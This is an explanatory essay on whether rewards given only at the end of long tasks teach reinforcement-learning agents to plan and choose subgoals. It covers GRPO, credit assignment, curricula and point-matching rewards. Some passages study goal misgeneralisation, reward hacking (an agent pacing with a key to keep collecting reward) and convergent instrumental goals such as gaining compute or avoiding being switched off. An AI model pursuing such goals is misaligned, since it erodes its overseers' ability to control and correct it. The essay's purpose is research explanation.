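# Can rewards given only at the end of long tasks teach general planning and the choice of subgoals?

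## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical signal, called the reward. In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the right answers, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards for what it tries, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games and control robots and, more recently, to turn large language models into agents that search the web and write software.

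In many of these systems, the agent receives a single reward at the end of a long task, based only on whether or how well it completed the task. But long tasks require many intermediate steps. A programmer has to reproduce a bug before repairing it, and someone locked out of an account has to find the password before logging in. The final reward doesn't identify these steps. The open question is whether this kind of training teaches an agent to choose useful intermediate steps for itself, and whether that skill transfers to tasks it never trained on.

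### States, actions and values

In a simple example, an agent starts in a small room laid out as a grid. A key lies on the floor, and a prize lies behind a locked door in the far wall. The agent moves one square at a time and picks up the key by stepping on it. The door opens only if the agent has the key. The shortest route takes twelve moves: five to the key, four more to the door and three more to the prize. Reaching the prize earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Everything else, including picking up the key, earns 0.

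The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which in this example means where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The *actions* are the moves available. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions, or of dependent stages, between the start and the reward. In the notation of *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, the agent in state $S_t$ takes action $A_t$, and the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$.

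The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number that is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the return the agent can expect from that state by following $\pi$: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$.

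Value must be distinguished from reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that follows the shortest route, the starting square has a value of $0.9^{11}$, about 0.31. Once the agent has the key, with seven moves to go, the value rises to $0.9^{6}$, about 0.53. The key itself brings no reward and is valuable only because it makes the prize reachable.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) defines instrumental goals as means to an end and terminal, or final, goals as ends in themselves. In reinforcement learning terms, an instrumental goal is a state with little or no reward but high value. A *subgoal* is any intermediate state an agent aims for on the way to its final goal. *Instrumental subgoal choice*, the skill at issue here, means picking a subgoal because it helps reach the current final goal, and dropping it when it does not.

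### One reward at the end

An *outcome-only reward* is a reward given once, at the end of an episode, that depends only on whether or how well the agent completed the task. The room has one, and so do most tasks on which developers train language-model agents, where a program checks the final answer or runs the finished code.

How does a number at the end change decisions made near the beginning? The commonest answer is a *policy gradient*, a training method that makes the actions of well-rewarded episodes more likely. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the plain version for an agent that receives a single terminal reward between 0 and 1:

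$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, $J$ for the expected reward, and $\tau$ for the trajectory, the full record of one episode. Each term in the sum is the direction in which $\theta$ must move to make one action more likely in the state where the agent took it. The reward $R(\tau)$ is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term equally. If an agent wanders into a corner, comes back, takes the key and reaches the prize, the update reinforces the detour as much as the step onto the key. Training distinguishes the two only over many episodes, because the agent never reaches the prize without the key but often reaches it without the detour.

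This raw update is noisy, and Xi and colleagues, like many developers of language-model agents, use a refinement called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an older method, PPO, which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate values along the way. With language models the reward usually arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which makes it hard to train that second network to be accurate at every token. GRPO does without it. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

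$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards. In the binary form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, $R_i$ is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent tries the room eight times and reaches the prize twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt then carries that attempt's score. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the group gives the policy no reason to prefer one attempt over another. (GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model, but the comparison within the group is the part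 that matters here.)

The alternative is to add *milestone rewards*, which are extra rewards for reaching specified intermediate steps, such as 0.2 for picking up the key. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematical reasoning called process supervision. A second model scores each reasoning step, and each token's score is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. In the room example, moves before the key would get credit from both the key and the prize, and moves after it would get credit only from the prize.

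Rewards for intermediate steps carry more information than a reward for the outcome alone, but they have a well-known risk. A chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Such rewards also make it harder to test whether an agent can choose its own subgoals. If the designer rewards an agent for fetching a key, the designer has chosen the subgoal, and the agent has shown only that it responds to reward. Rewarding only the outcome is a cleaner test, because an agent that fetches the key has not been given a separate reward for doing so.

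### Three agents that look the same

What, though, has such an agent learned? Suppose training always uses the same room, and three agents all reach the prize in twelve moves.

One has memorised the route. Its policy amounts to a list of moves, and the key is simply something that lies on the path.

Another picks up the key because this door needs it. If the door stood open, it would walk straight through.

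The last has come to value keys in themselves. It still goes on to the prize, because it values the prize somewhat too, but it wants the key whether or not there is anything to unlock. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal of this kind for a maze of keys and chests in which only chests bring reward. Its *proxy goal*, a stand-in that fits the true goal during training, credits $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In a room with one key and one locked door, the best behaviour under either the proxy goal or the true goal is the same twelve moves.

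Words like "value" need care when applied to a neural network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal" for a pattern in behaviour. They propose a formal test of whether an agent's trajectories are more probable if it is maximising some reward or if it is running a fixed program. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the agent meets a new situation and scores badly on the intended reward, but still appears to be maximising some other reward. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, but the definition still lets us say that an agent "values keys" without assuming that it has anything like desires.

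To tell the three agents apart, an experimenter has to change the room.

| Room | Memorised route | Key because the door needs it | Keys for their own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Prize in twelve moves | Prize in twelve moves | Prize in twelve moves |
| Key moved elsewhere | Arrives at a locked door without a key | Finds the key, then the prize | Finds the key, then the prize |
| Door already open | Goes by way of the key, then the prize | Goes straight to the prize | Goes by way of the key, then the prize |
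| Many spare keys added | Follows the old route to the prize | Takes one key, then the prize | Gathers keys first and may run out of time |

Each altered room distinguishes one agent from the other two but doesn't distinguish those two from each other, so it takes more than one change to tell all three apart. Researchers build tests this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places language-model agents in some grids where a key opens a door they must pass through, and in others where the key has no use.

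Training in the original room cannot separate the proxy goal from the true one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level *non-distinguishing* when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Playing more of these levels gives no signal against the proxy. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible average score, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy on every level. For example, if scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that does perfectly in 99 rooms and scores 0 in the hundredth averages within 0.01 of the best possible score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly argues that during training an agent can encounter the information needed to tell two goals apart and still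 learn the wrong one, as long as the wrong one scores well.

These results show what can happen, but the kind of agent that training tends to produce depends on what is easiest for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the true goal, because they may rest on simpler features and may come up more often. For example, an agent that has to find several keys in every episode gets far more practice at finding keys than at winning prizes.

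### What "learns to plan" can mean

When people say that a system has learned to plan, they usually have in mind an agent that takes the key because the door needs it. Such an agent may or may not be planning. *Planning* means choosing actions by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. The agent could be predicting that the door will stay shut without the key and turning back to fetch it. Or training could have installed a rule, such as "if the door is locked and you don't have the key, go to the key", that produces the right action without looking ahead. The two agents would behave identically in every room of the table, but differently when they met an obstacle the rule does not cover.

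So saying that an agent has learned to plan can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest claim is that it solves the tasks it trained on, which it can do by memorising a route. *Same-environment transfer* is better performance on new tasks in the training environment, such as rooms with other layouts, more doors, or keys in unfamiliar places. This rules out a memorised route, but the agent could still be the rule-follower, or the key collector if every new room still needs its keys. *Cross-environment transfer* is better performance in environments with different rules, observations or actions, such as a door worked by a lever, a household described in text, or a computer system that requires a credential. Xi and colleagues build their study around the same division. They test agents on tasks of a different difficulty within one environment, then on environments that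 differ in background knowledge, observations and available actions.

Success on long tasks does not settle which of these claims is true. An agent can memorise a thousand-move route as well as a twelve-move one if the route never changes, so variety among the tasks matters more than their length. Even success on varied tasks may not show which goal the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent which is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. The theorem supports inferring understanding from success, but it takes the agent's goal as given. Two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards, and the agent's understanding of doors and keys serves either one.

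When a language model succeeds across environments, the skill may come from its pretraining rather than from the rewards. For example, the model may have already learned from text that keys open locked doors. An experimenter has to compare the model before and after reward training to credit that training with the skill.

### Why the answer matters

For capability, the question is how far developers can get by rewarding only results. Rewarding milestones requires someone to know the useful steps in advance, and often nobody does for a hard research problem or a large software project. *Discovering Temporal Structure* argues that reusable solutions to subtasks help an agent explore, trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it, and apply what it learned to new situations. Much of that overview concerns *options*, which are reusable courses of behaviour with rules for where they can start,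 how they act and when they stop. Language-model agents also need ways to handle subtasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes their work as a loop of setting a goal, acting, updating on the feedback and comparing the result with the goal. The loop repeats at smaller scales as large goals break into sub-goals. The paper's reward had no explicit term for forming precise local goals or for keeping the parent goal stable. If outcome-only training can produce such habits without rewarding them directly, and the habits transfer, developers can target tasks that no one knows how to break down.

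It matters for safety which of the three agents training produces. An agent that has memorised a route is mostly harmless outside its room. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, which causes accidents, because the capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. An agent can acquire a wrong goal by treating means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* studies an assistant that infers what a person wants from the person's choices, and finds that this mistake can lead to very bad results when rewarding states are hard to return to and merely useful ones are easy to return to. For example, if an agent can collect a prize only once but can visit a key hook forever, and it values the hook for its own sake, it may never leave the hook.

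An agent that chooses subgoals well raises a separate concern, even if it values only the prize. Some subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, help with many different final goals. Researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals*. An agent that can work out that it needs a key to open a door may also be able to work out that it needs more computing power to finish a task, or that it can't finish if someone switches it off.

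## How a final reward reaches earlier decisions, and what happens as tasks get longer

An agent can learn to choose a subgoal only if the reward at the end of the task changes how likely it is to make that choice. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward. Longer tasks involve more decisions to sort through. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, treats credit assignment as a central technical problem in training such agents.

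### One update, step by step

In the locked-room example, two of the eight attempts reached the prize and scored +1.73 each, and the other six ran out of time and scored −0.58 each. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score, which *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), like most work on GRPO, calls the *advantage*. The update therefore makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. The agent then makes eight new attempts with the slightly changed policy, and the cycle repeats.

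Suppose three of the six failures also picked up the key but dawdled afterwards. Those three pickups lose credit even though nothing was wrong with them. Picking up the key still gets a positive total across the group, because two scores of +1.73 and three of −0.58 add up to +1.73. A pointless detour into a corner, made in one success and three failures, gets a total of zero.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) states that without labels on individual steps, a learner can tell whether a step was right only from how it changes the distribution of outcomes.

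Eight attempts are a small sample, and a lucky success gets more weight when successes are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each success has a weight of $\sqrt{\text{failures}/\text{successes}}$. That weight is 1 if four of eight attempts succeed, but 2.65 if only one does. Every move in the successful attempt gets this weight, even if the attempt succeeded by luck.

Decisions that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, prove that the expected squared size of the gradient at the network's output depends on how uncertain the policy is. It is 0.5 for an even choice between two actions and about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 choice. Most of the update therefore goes to decisions where the policy was uncertain, whether or not they mattered. Wang and colleagues rescale the credit so that confident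 steps count for more, and report gains over GRPO on simulated shopping, household tasks and web search.

### Passing credit back through a value function

Older methods such as PPO can assign credit more selectively, using their second network to predict the value of each state. With a single final reward of 1 and no discounting, the value is simply the chance of success from that state. The network learns backwards from the end. Once the agent has reached the prize a few times, the square next to it gets a high value, then the square before that, and so on back towards the key. The rule behind this is the *Bellman equation*, which Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, write for the best possible policy as

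$$Q^\star(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^\star(s')\right], \qquad V^\star(s) = \max_a Q^\star(s,a)$$

where $V^\star(s)$ is the value of a state, $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The same two quantities exist for the agent's current policy, and their difference, $Q - V$, shows how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average. That difference can replace the shared score.

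In the group above, two of the eight attempts succeeded, and both were among the five that picked up the key. A value network that had learned these frequencies would assign a value of 0.25 to the start and 0.40 to the position with the key. Picking up the key therefore earns +0.15, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the agent then dawdles until time runs out, the wasted moves together receive −0.40. The attempt's total is still −0.25, its result minus the value at the start, but the penalty now falls on the dawdling.

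GRPO gives up this finer credit to avoid the extra computation and inaccuracy of the second network. That network also learns from the same final rewards as the policy, so if no attempt has succeeded, it can't learn which states are better than others.

Developers can also estimate the value of an intermediate point by having the agent finish the task from there many times and counting the successes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each step with the advantage function of any policy leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using $Q$ alone can fail because it rewards the agent again at every step for being in a good position, whereas advantages along an attempt add up to the overall improvement. An agent rewarded with $Q$ might, for example, pace up and down holding the key to keep collecting reward.

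### Why long tasks run out of successes

Suppose a task has $n$ stages, each of which depends on the one before, and the agent passes each stage with probability $p = 0.9$. It completes the task with probability $p^n$, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p^n)^8$.

| Stages | One attempt succeeds | At least one of eight succeeds | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
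| 1 | 90% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 3 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.02% | about 38,000 |

When all eight attempts fail, they all score zero, even if the agent passed 99 stages in one and none in another. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative, and on the one-stage task that happens 43% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the group has $k$ attempts, the chance of an uninformative group is $q^k + (1-q)^k$, which *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses as its reference. According to that paper, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model may still shift the policy after such a group, but that shift doesn't depend on which attempt went better.

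A common remedy, called DAPO, drops the uninformative groups and samples more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates training on 6,000 tasks with groups of eight. DAPO learned fastest of the three methods but needed 3.5 times the sampling. The share of uninformative groups also grew during training, as the simulated policies began to succeed every time on more tasks. Resampling is practical when the agent sometimes succeeds, but on the 100-stage task it would take about 4,700 groups to find one that contained a success.

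Real tasks are easier than this in some ways. Stages vary in difficulty, and an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. The result is also very sensitive to $p$. An agent that passes each stage with probability 0.99 completes all 100 stages 37% of the time, about as often as the 0.9 agent completes ten. The agent's ability before training therefore matters a great deal.

A single final reward does not by itself make a task hard to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that sparse rewards are a poor measure of difficulty, and that learning is hard when the agent's actions carry little information about its returns. If only one decision in a thousand-move task matters, and the agent gets it right half the time, a final reward will teach that decision quickly. In the chain of stages, however, getting the first stage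 right raises the chance of success from zero to only $p^{n-1}$, so the final reward carries almost no information about that stage.

Other analyses find the same exponential decline. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer at the start of training, the gradient on long chained tasks is exponentially small even when an attempt earns a reward. *h1* (2025) finds that training directly on long tasks needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon, and that a curriculum from short tasks to long ones avoids this growth.

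### Progressive point matching

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) work out how fast the training signal fades and test a way to restore it. They describe a task as a graph of *reasoning points*, intermediate results such as a proved lemma. Some points are prerequisites for others, and all lead to the final answer.

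Their theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions. The policy attempts one point per turn and, given the prerequisites, reaches each point with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The statistical link between success at a turn and the gradient is the same at every turn. Under these assumptions, the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the gradient from one attempt, meaning the size of its average divided by its standard deviation, is of order $p^{n/2}$ when the only reward is at the end.

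Only a fraction $p^n$ of attempts earn any reward, so the average gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $p^n$. Its standard deviation shrinks only as the square root of that, $p^{n/2}$, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation also shrinks as $p^{n/2}$. With $p = 0.9$, that factor is about 0.59 for ten stages, 0.07 for 50 and 0.005 for 100. Averaging over $N$ attempts improves the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of attempts needed for a usable signal grows as $1/p^n$, the same rate as in the table.

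*Progressive point matching* gives credit for the points an attempt reaches along the way. It needs a reference solution for each task. A language model extracts a list of reasoning points from that solution, and another model, acting as judge, counts how many of them the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. (The segments are turns of a dialogue or equal chunks of text.) If $\phi(s_t)$ is the count so far, the reward for a segment is the increase:

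$$\hat{r}(s_t,a_t) = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

When each turn gets its own reward in this way, the signal-to-noise ratio no longer collapses. For $n$ separate puzzles it grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and for a strict sequence it stays constant. In the least favourable graphs, where one unlikely step opens up a large number of points at once, it can still fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a strict sequence, the signal comes mostly from the early stages. With $p = 0.9$, an average attempt gets through about nine stages, however long the task is, so stage 60 gets hardly any signal until the agent has become more reliable at the stages before it.

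Rewarding intermediate points could teach an agent to collect points instead of finishing. Fu and colleagues prevent this with a rule they call shortcutting. An attempt gets credit for a point once it has reached everything that depends on that point, so reaching the final answer earns full credit even by a completely different route. The segment rewards add up to the final count, $\phi(s_T)$, whose maximum is $n$. A policy can average $n$ only by always reaching the answer, so the best policies are the same as under a final reward.

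The proof assumes that some policy can reach the answer with certainty. Without that assumption, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always reaches nine of ten points but never the answer, while another reaches the answer half the time and otherwise gets nothing. The second policy earns more final reward on average, but the first earns more from point matching, with an average of nine points against five. Something similar can happen when the limit on an attempt's length is too short for a full solution, and Fu and colleagues say that the best behaviour under such a limit is to maximise partial progress.

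For their experiments they first built tasks whose length they could control. One consisted of several independent arithmetic puzzles, all of which the model had to solve. Another was a sequence of operations on a matrix, each applied to the result of the last. On both, the advantage of point matching over a final reward grew with the number of stages, and it grew faster on the independent puzzles, as the theorem predicts. They then moved to synthetic word problems that don't divide into turns. These are the success rates after 400 million training tokens, by number of operations:

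| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On short problems, rewarding only the final answer was enough. At 16 operations, rewarding points made a large difference, and at 24 it helped only when each segment got its own score. The version in the table adds the final reward to the point rewards. Without the final reward, success at 24 operations fell to 6.3%, below training on final answers alone. Fu and colleagues found that the final reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the length limit.

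The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, though it sometimes solved them when given the first ten paragraphs of a solution. After training on final answers with 16,384 tokens per attempt, the model solved 0.4% of the problems, the same as before training. Point matching, trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, raised this to 3.5%, and raised pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, from 2.3% to 14.8%. About 95% of its attempts were usable for training, compared with about 0.2% under a final reward. On a different set of problems, which the model could already solve some of the time, the methods' results were much closer. Point matching scored 45.9% on the test problems and GRPO 44.1%, while GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition (56.0% to 53.5%).

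These results show how much a final reward can miss on long tasks, but they aren't evidence that an agent can find subgoals on its own, because the reference solution supplies them. One variant suggests that leaving the agent some choice helps. When the reward required the points in the same order as the reference solution, the success rate on the hardest problems was only 0.04%.

### When a final reward is enough

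There is also a body of theory in which feedback on outcomes is hardly worse than feedback on every step. Jia and colleagues study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They look for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fill those in, and hand the completed data to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most of order

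$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. If the other terms stay fixed, a horizon ten times as long needs 1,000 times as many attempts. That is expensive, but it is nothing like the chain of stages, where going from 100 stages to 1,000 multiplies the attempts needed by about $10^{41}$.

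The proof that step rewards can be estimated from totals relies on states that many attempts share. Within a single attempt, an overestimate early on can cancel an underestimate later. But if several routes lead to the door with the key, and several continuations lead from there, the data contain many combinations of beginnings and endings. Errors in the beginnings would have to cancel errors in all the endings they combine with, which is possible only if the errors are nearly constant across beginnings and across endings.

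The catch is in $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, the *state-action concentrability coefficient*. It measures how well the recorded attempts cover the behaviour of the policy that one wants to evaluate:

$$C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s_h,a_h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ at step $h$ and takes action $a_h$, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that produced the recordings. Suppose a task has 50 switches, each adding a small reward when set correctly, and the recordings come from a policy that sets them at random. A perfect policy sets each switch correctly twice as often as the random one, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. The learner can work out each switch's contribution separately, so it doesn't matter that the random policy sets all 50 correctly only once in $2^{50}$ attempts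 on average.

Coverage is far worse in the chain of dependent stages. A perfect policy always passes all $n$ stages, and the 0.9 agent does so with probability $0.9^n$, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is at least $1/0.9^n$, or about 38,000 for 100 stages. The coefficient therefore includes the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues found. Labeling every step of a fixed set of recordings wouldn't remove this growth, since Jia and colleagues note that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$. Point matching avoids it because the agent keeps making new attempts. Rewards for early stages make the agent better at those stages, so it reaches later ones more often.

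Coverage is even harder to achieve with language models. If the state is all the text so far, two attempts never reach the same state once their wording differs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their coefficient essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially worse. By using reasoning points, Fu and colleagues in effect assume that the wording doesn't matter and that two different proofs of a lemma leave the model in the same position.

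Experiments have found an advantage for step-level feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were more accurate at picking the best of 500 solutions to mathematics problems than models trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data tested. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from the algorithms rather than from a basic lack of information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that training a model to check chains of $n$ reasoning steps takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

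An agent that collects its own data has to find the reward itself. For example, a lock with ten dials of ten digits each might give a reward only when it opens. If the dials give no sign of progress, the agent can only try combinations, and there are ten billion of them. If each dial clicks once it and all the dials before it are right, a person who works through the dials in order needs at most 100 tries. The clicks carry no reward, but they show which partial combinations are worth keeping. A plain policy gradient would not benefit from them, because it makes no reward-driven update until the lock opens.

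Chen and colleagues give a method that explores more like the patient person. Among all the estimates of rewards and values that fit its data reasonably well, it acts on the most optimistic one, so it either collects the predicted reward or gets evidence that the estimate was wrong. It finds a nearly optimal policy in at most on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, leaving out factors for the size of the function classes, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if a single distribution over states and actions can cover everything that any policy under consideration might do. On the clicking lock it is at most 20 however many dials there are, since each dial has only two situations (all correct so far, or not) and ten digits. On the silent lock it is $10^n$, because the only useful description of the state is the whole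 sequence of digits.

The guarantee also requires that the candidate functions include a good approximation to the true rewards and values (*realizability*), and that a further class of functions can represent the results of applying the Bellman equation to them (*completeness*). The algorithm also has to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution in general. Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for environments without randomness, which doesn't need completeness.

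They also prove that the gap can be exponential in tasks with only two steps. In the class of tasks they construct, the dynamics are known and the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward for each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough, but with only the total, any method needs a number exponential in $d$. Step rewards let the learner exploit the simple form of each reward function instead of relying on coverage, but the sum of the two rewards no longer has that form.

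For a language model, coverage depends largely on what the model could do before reward training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified model that must produce one correct sequence of $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each. If the starting model already gives the correct sequence with probability $\alpha$, the number of scored attempts needed to train it on final rewards is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the starting model is no better than chance, training takes on the order of $k^N$ attempts in the worst case, and the paper proves that no other algorithm with only outcome rewards can do substantially better. A checker that confirms each token as it is produced reduces this to about $Nk$ attempts. With ten tokens and ten choices for each, the two figures are ten billion and 100, the same as for the two locks.

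Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the amount of feedback a model needs from the amount of computation. They assume that the best policy depends on a limited number of known features of an answer, so scoring one answer gives information about many others. Deliberate exploration can then keep the number of scored answers small even if the starting model almost never produces a good one. But the model still has to generate candidates. With weak regularisation towards the starting model, the number it must generate is at least on the order of the coverage coefficient, which is roughly the number of samples it takes to find a good answer by chance. Under stronger assumptions, exploring token by token makes the computation depend on coverage of the next token instead of coverage of whole answers. The difference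 can be large. For example, an agent that passes each of 100 stages with probability 0.9 needs about 38,000 attempts on average to complete the whole chain once, but only 1.1 to pass the next stage.

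## Curricula and milestone rewards that supply the missing signal

When an agent almost never finishes a long task, a final reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Developers can rearrange the training so that the agent succeeds more often, divide the credit for its successes more finely, or reward steps along the way. All of these add information that the final reward lacks. A higher success rate doesn't show that the agent has learned to choose subgoals, because the developers may have chosen them.

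### Chaining short problems into long ones

A *curriculum* is an ordering of training tasks, usually from short or easy to long or hard. *h1* builds one from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, by making each problem depend on the answer to the one before. In one example, the answer to the first problem is the $10 a babysitter earns. The second problem is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and its answer, 5, is the number of pages in a letter in the third problem. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is right. Training starts with single problems and moves to chains of two, three, four and then five, with 200 steps at each length.

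The model was Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small open model. Three controls used the same amount of computation but chose the lengths differently. These are the success rates on new problems, by length of chain:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
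| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Short to long | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Practice on single problems barely helped with chains. The starting model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 69% of pairs if mistakes were independent, but it solved only 35%. *h1* attributes the difference to separate skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers and reusing them correctly. Training only on chains of five failed because the model rarely earned a reward. A shortage of rewards can't fully explain why mixed training left the model much worse at chains than before, since a fifth of the problems were single ones, which it usually solved.

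The paper's theory doesn't cover mixed training, only how working up to the full task avoids the exponential growth in attempts. Under the curriculum, the model moves on once it passes the current stage with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. To complete all $H$ stages with probability $c$, it needs $(1-\varepsilon)^H \ge c$, which gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H}, \qquad N = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) = \Theta(H)$$

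where $N$ is the number of attempts per update. For 100 stages and a target of 50%, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.007 and $1/\varepsilon$ about 144, far below the 38,000 attempts per success of the 0.9 agent on the full chain. Rewarding every step gives the same linear growth as the curriculum.

The proof assumes that each stage has its own parameters, that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, and that the gradient doesn't fade too quickly as the model nears mastery. The experiment was less strict, and the model moved on from pairs while it was still failing 44% of them.

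The gains extended to harder mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the curriculum raised accuracy from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single GSM8K problems reached 6.9%. The paper's headline 2.06-fold improvement therefore amounts to about three correct answers out of 30 instead of one and a half. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, the curriculum raised accuracy from 64.2% to 69.2%, while ordinary training reached 66.2%. The curriculum model also still did better on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in its training, even when each model had 128 attempts.

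But chaining the problems already supplies most of the decomposition. The prompt lists the problems in the order the model should solve them, so the model never has to decide which quantity to work out first or whether a step is worth taking. It can learn to carry results forward, which is part of planning, but whoever built the chain has already chosen the subgoals.

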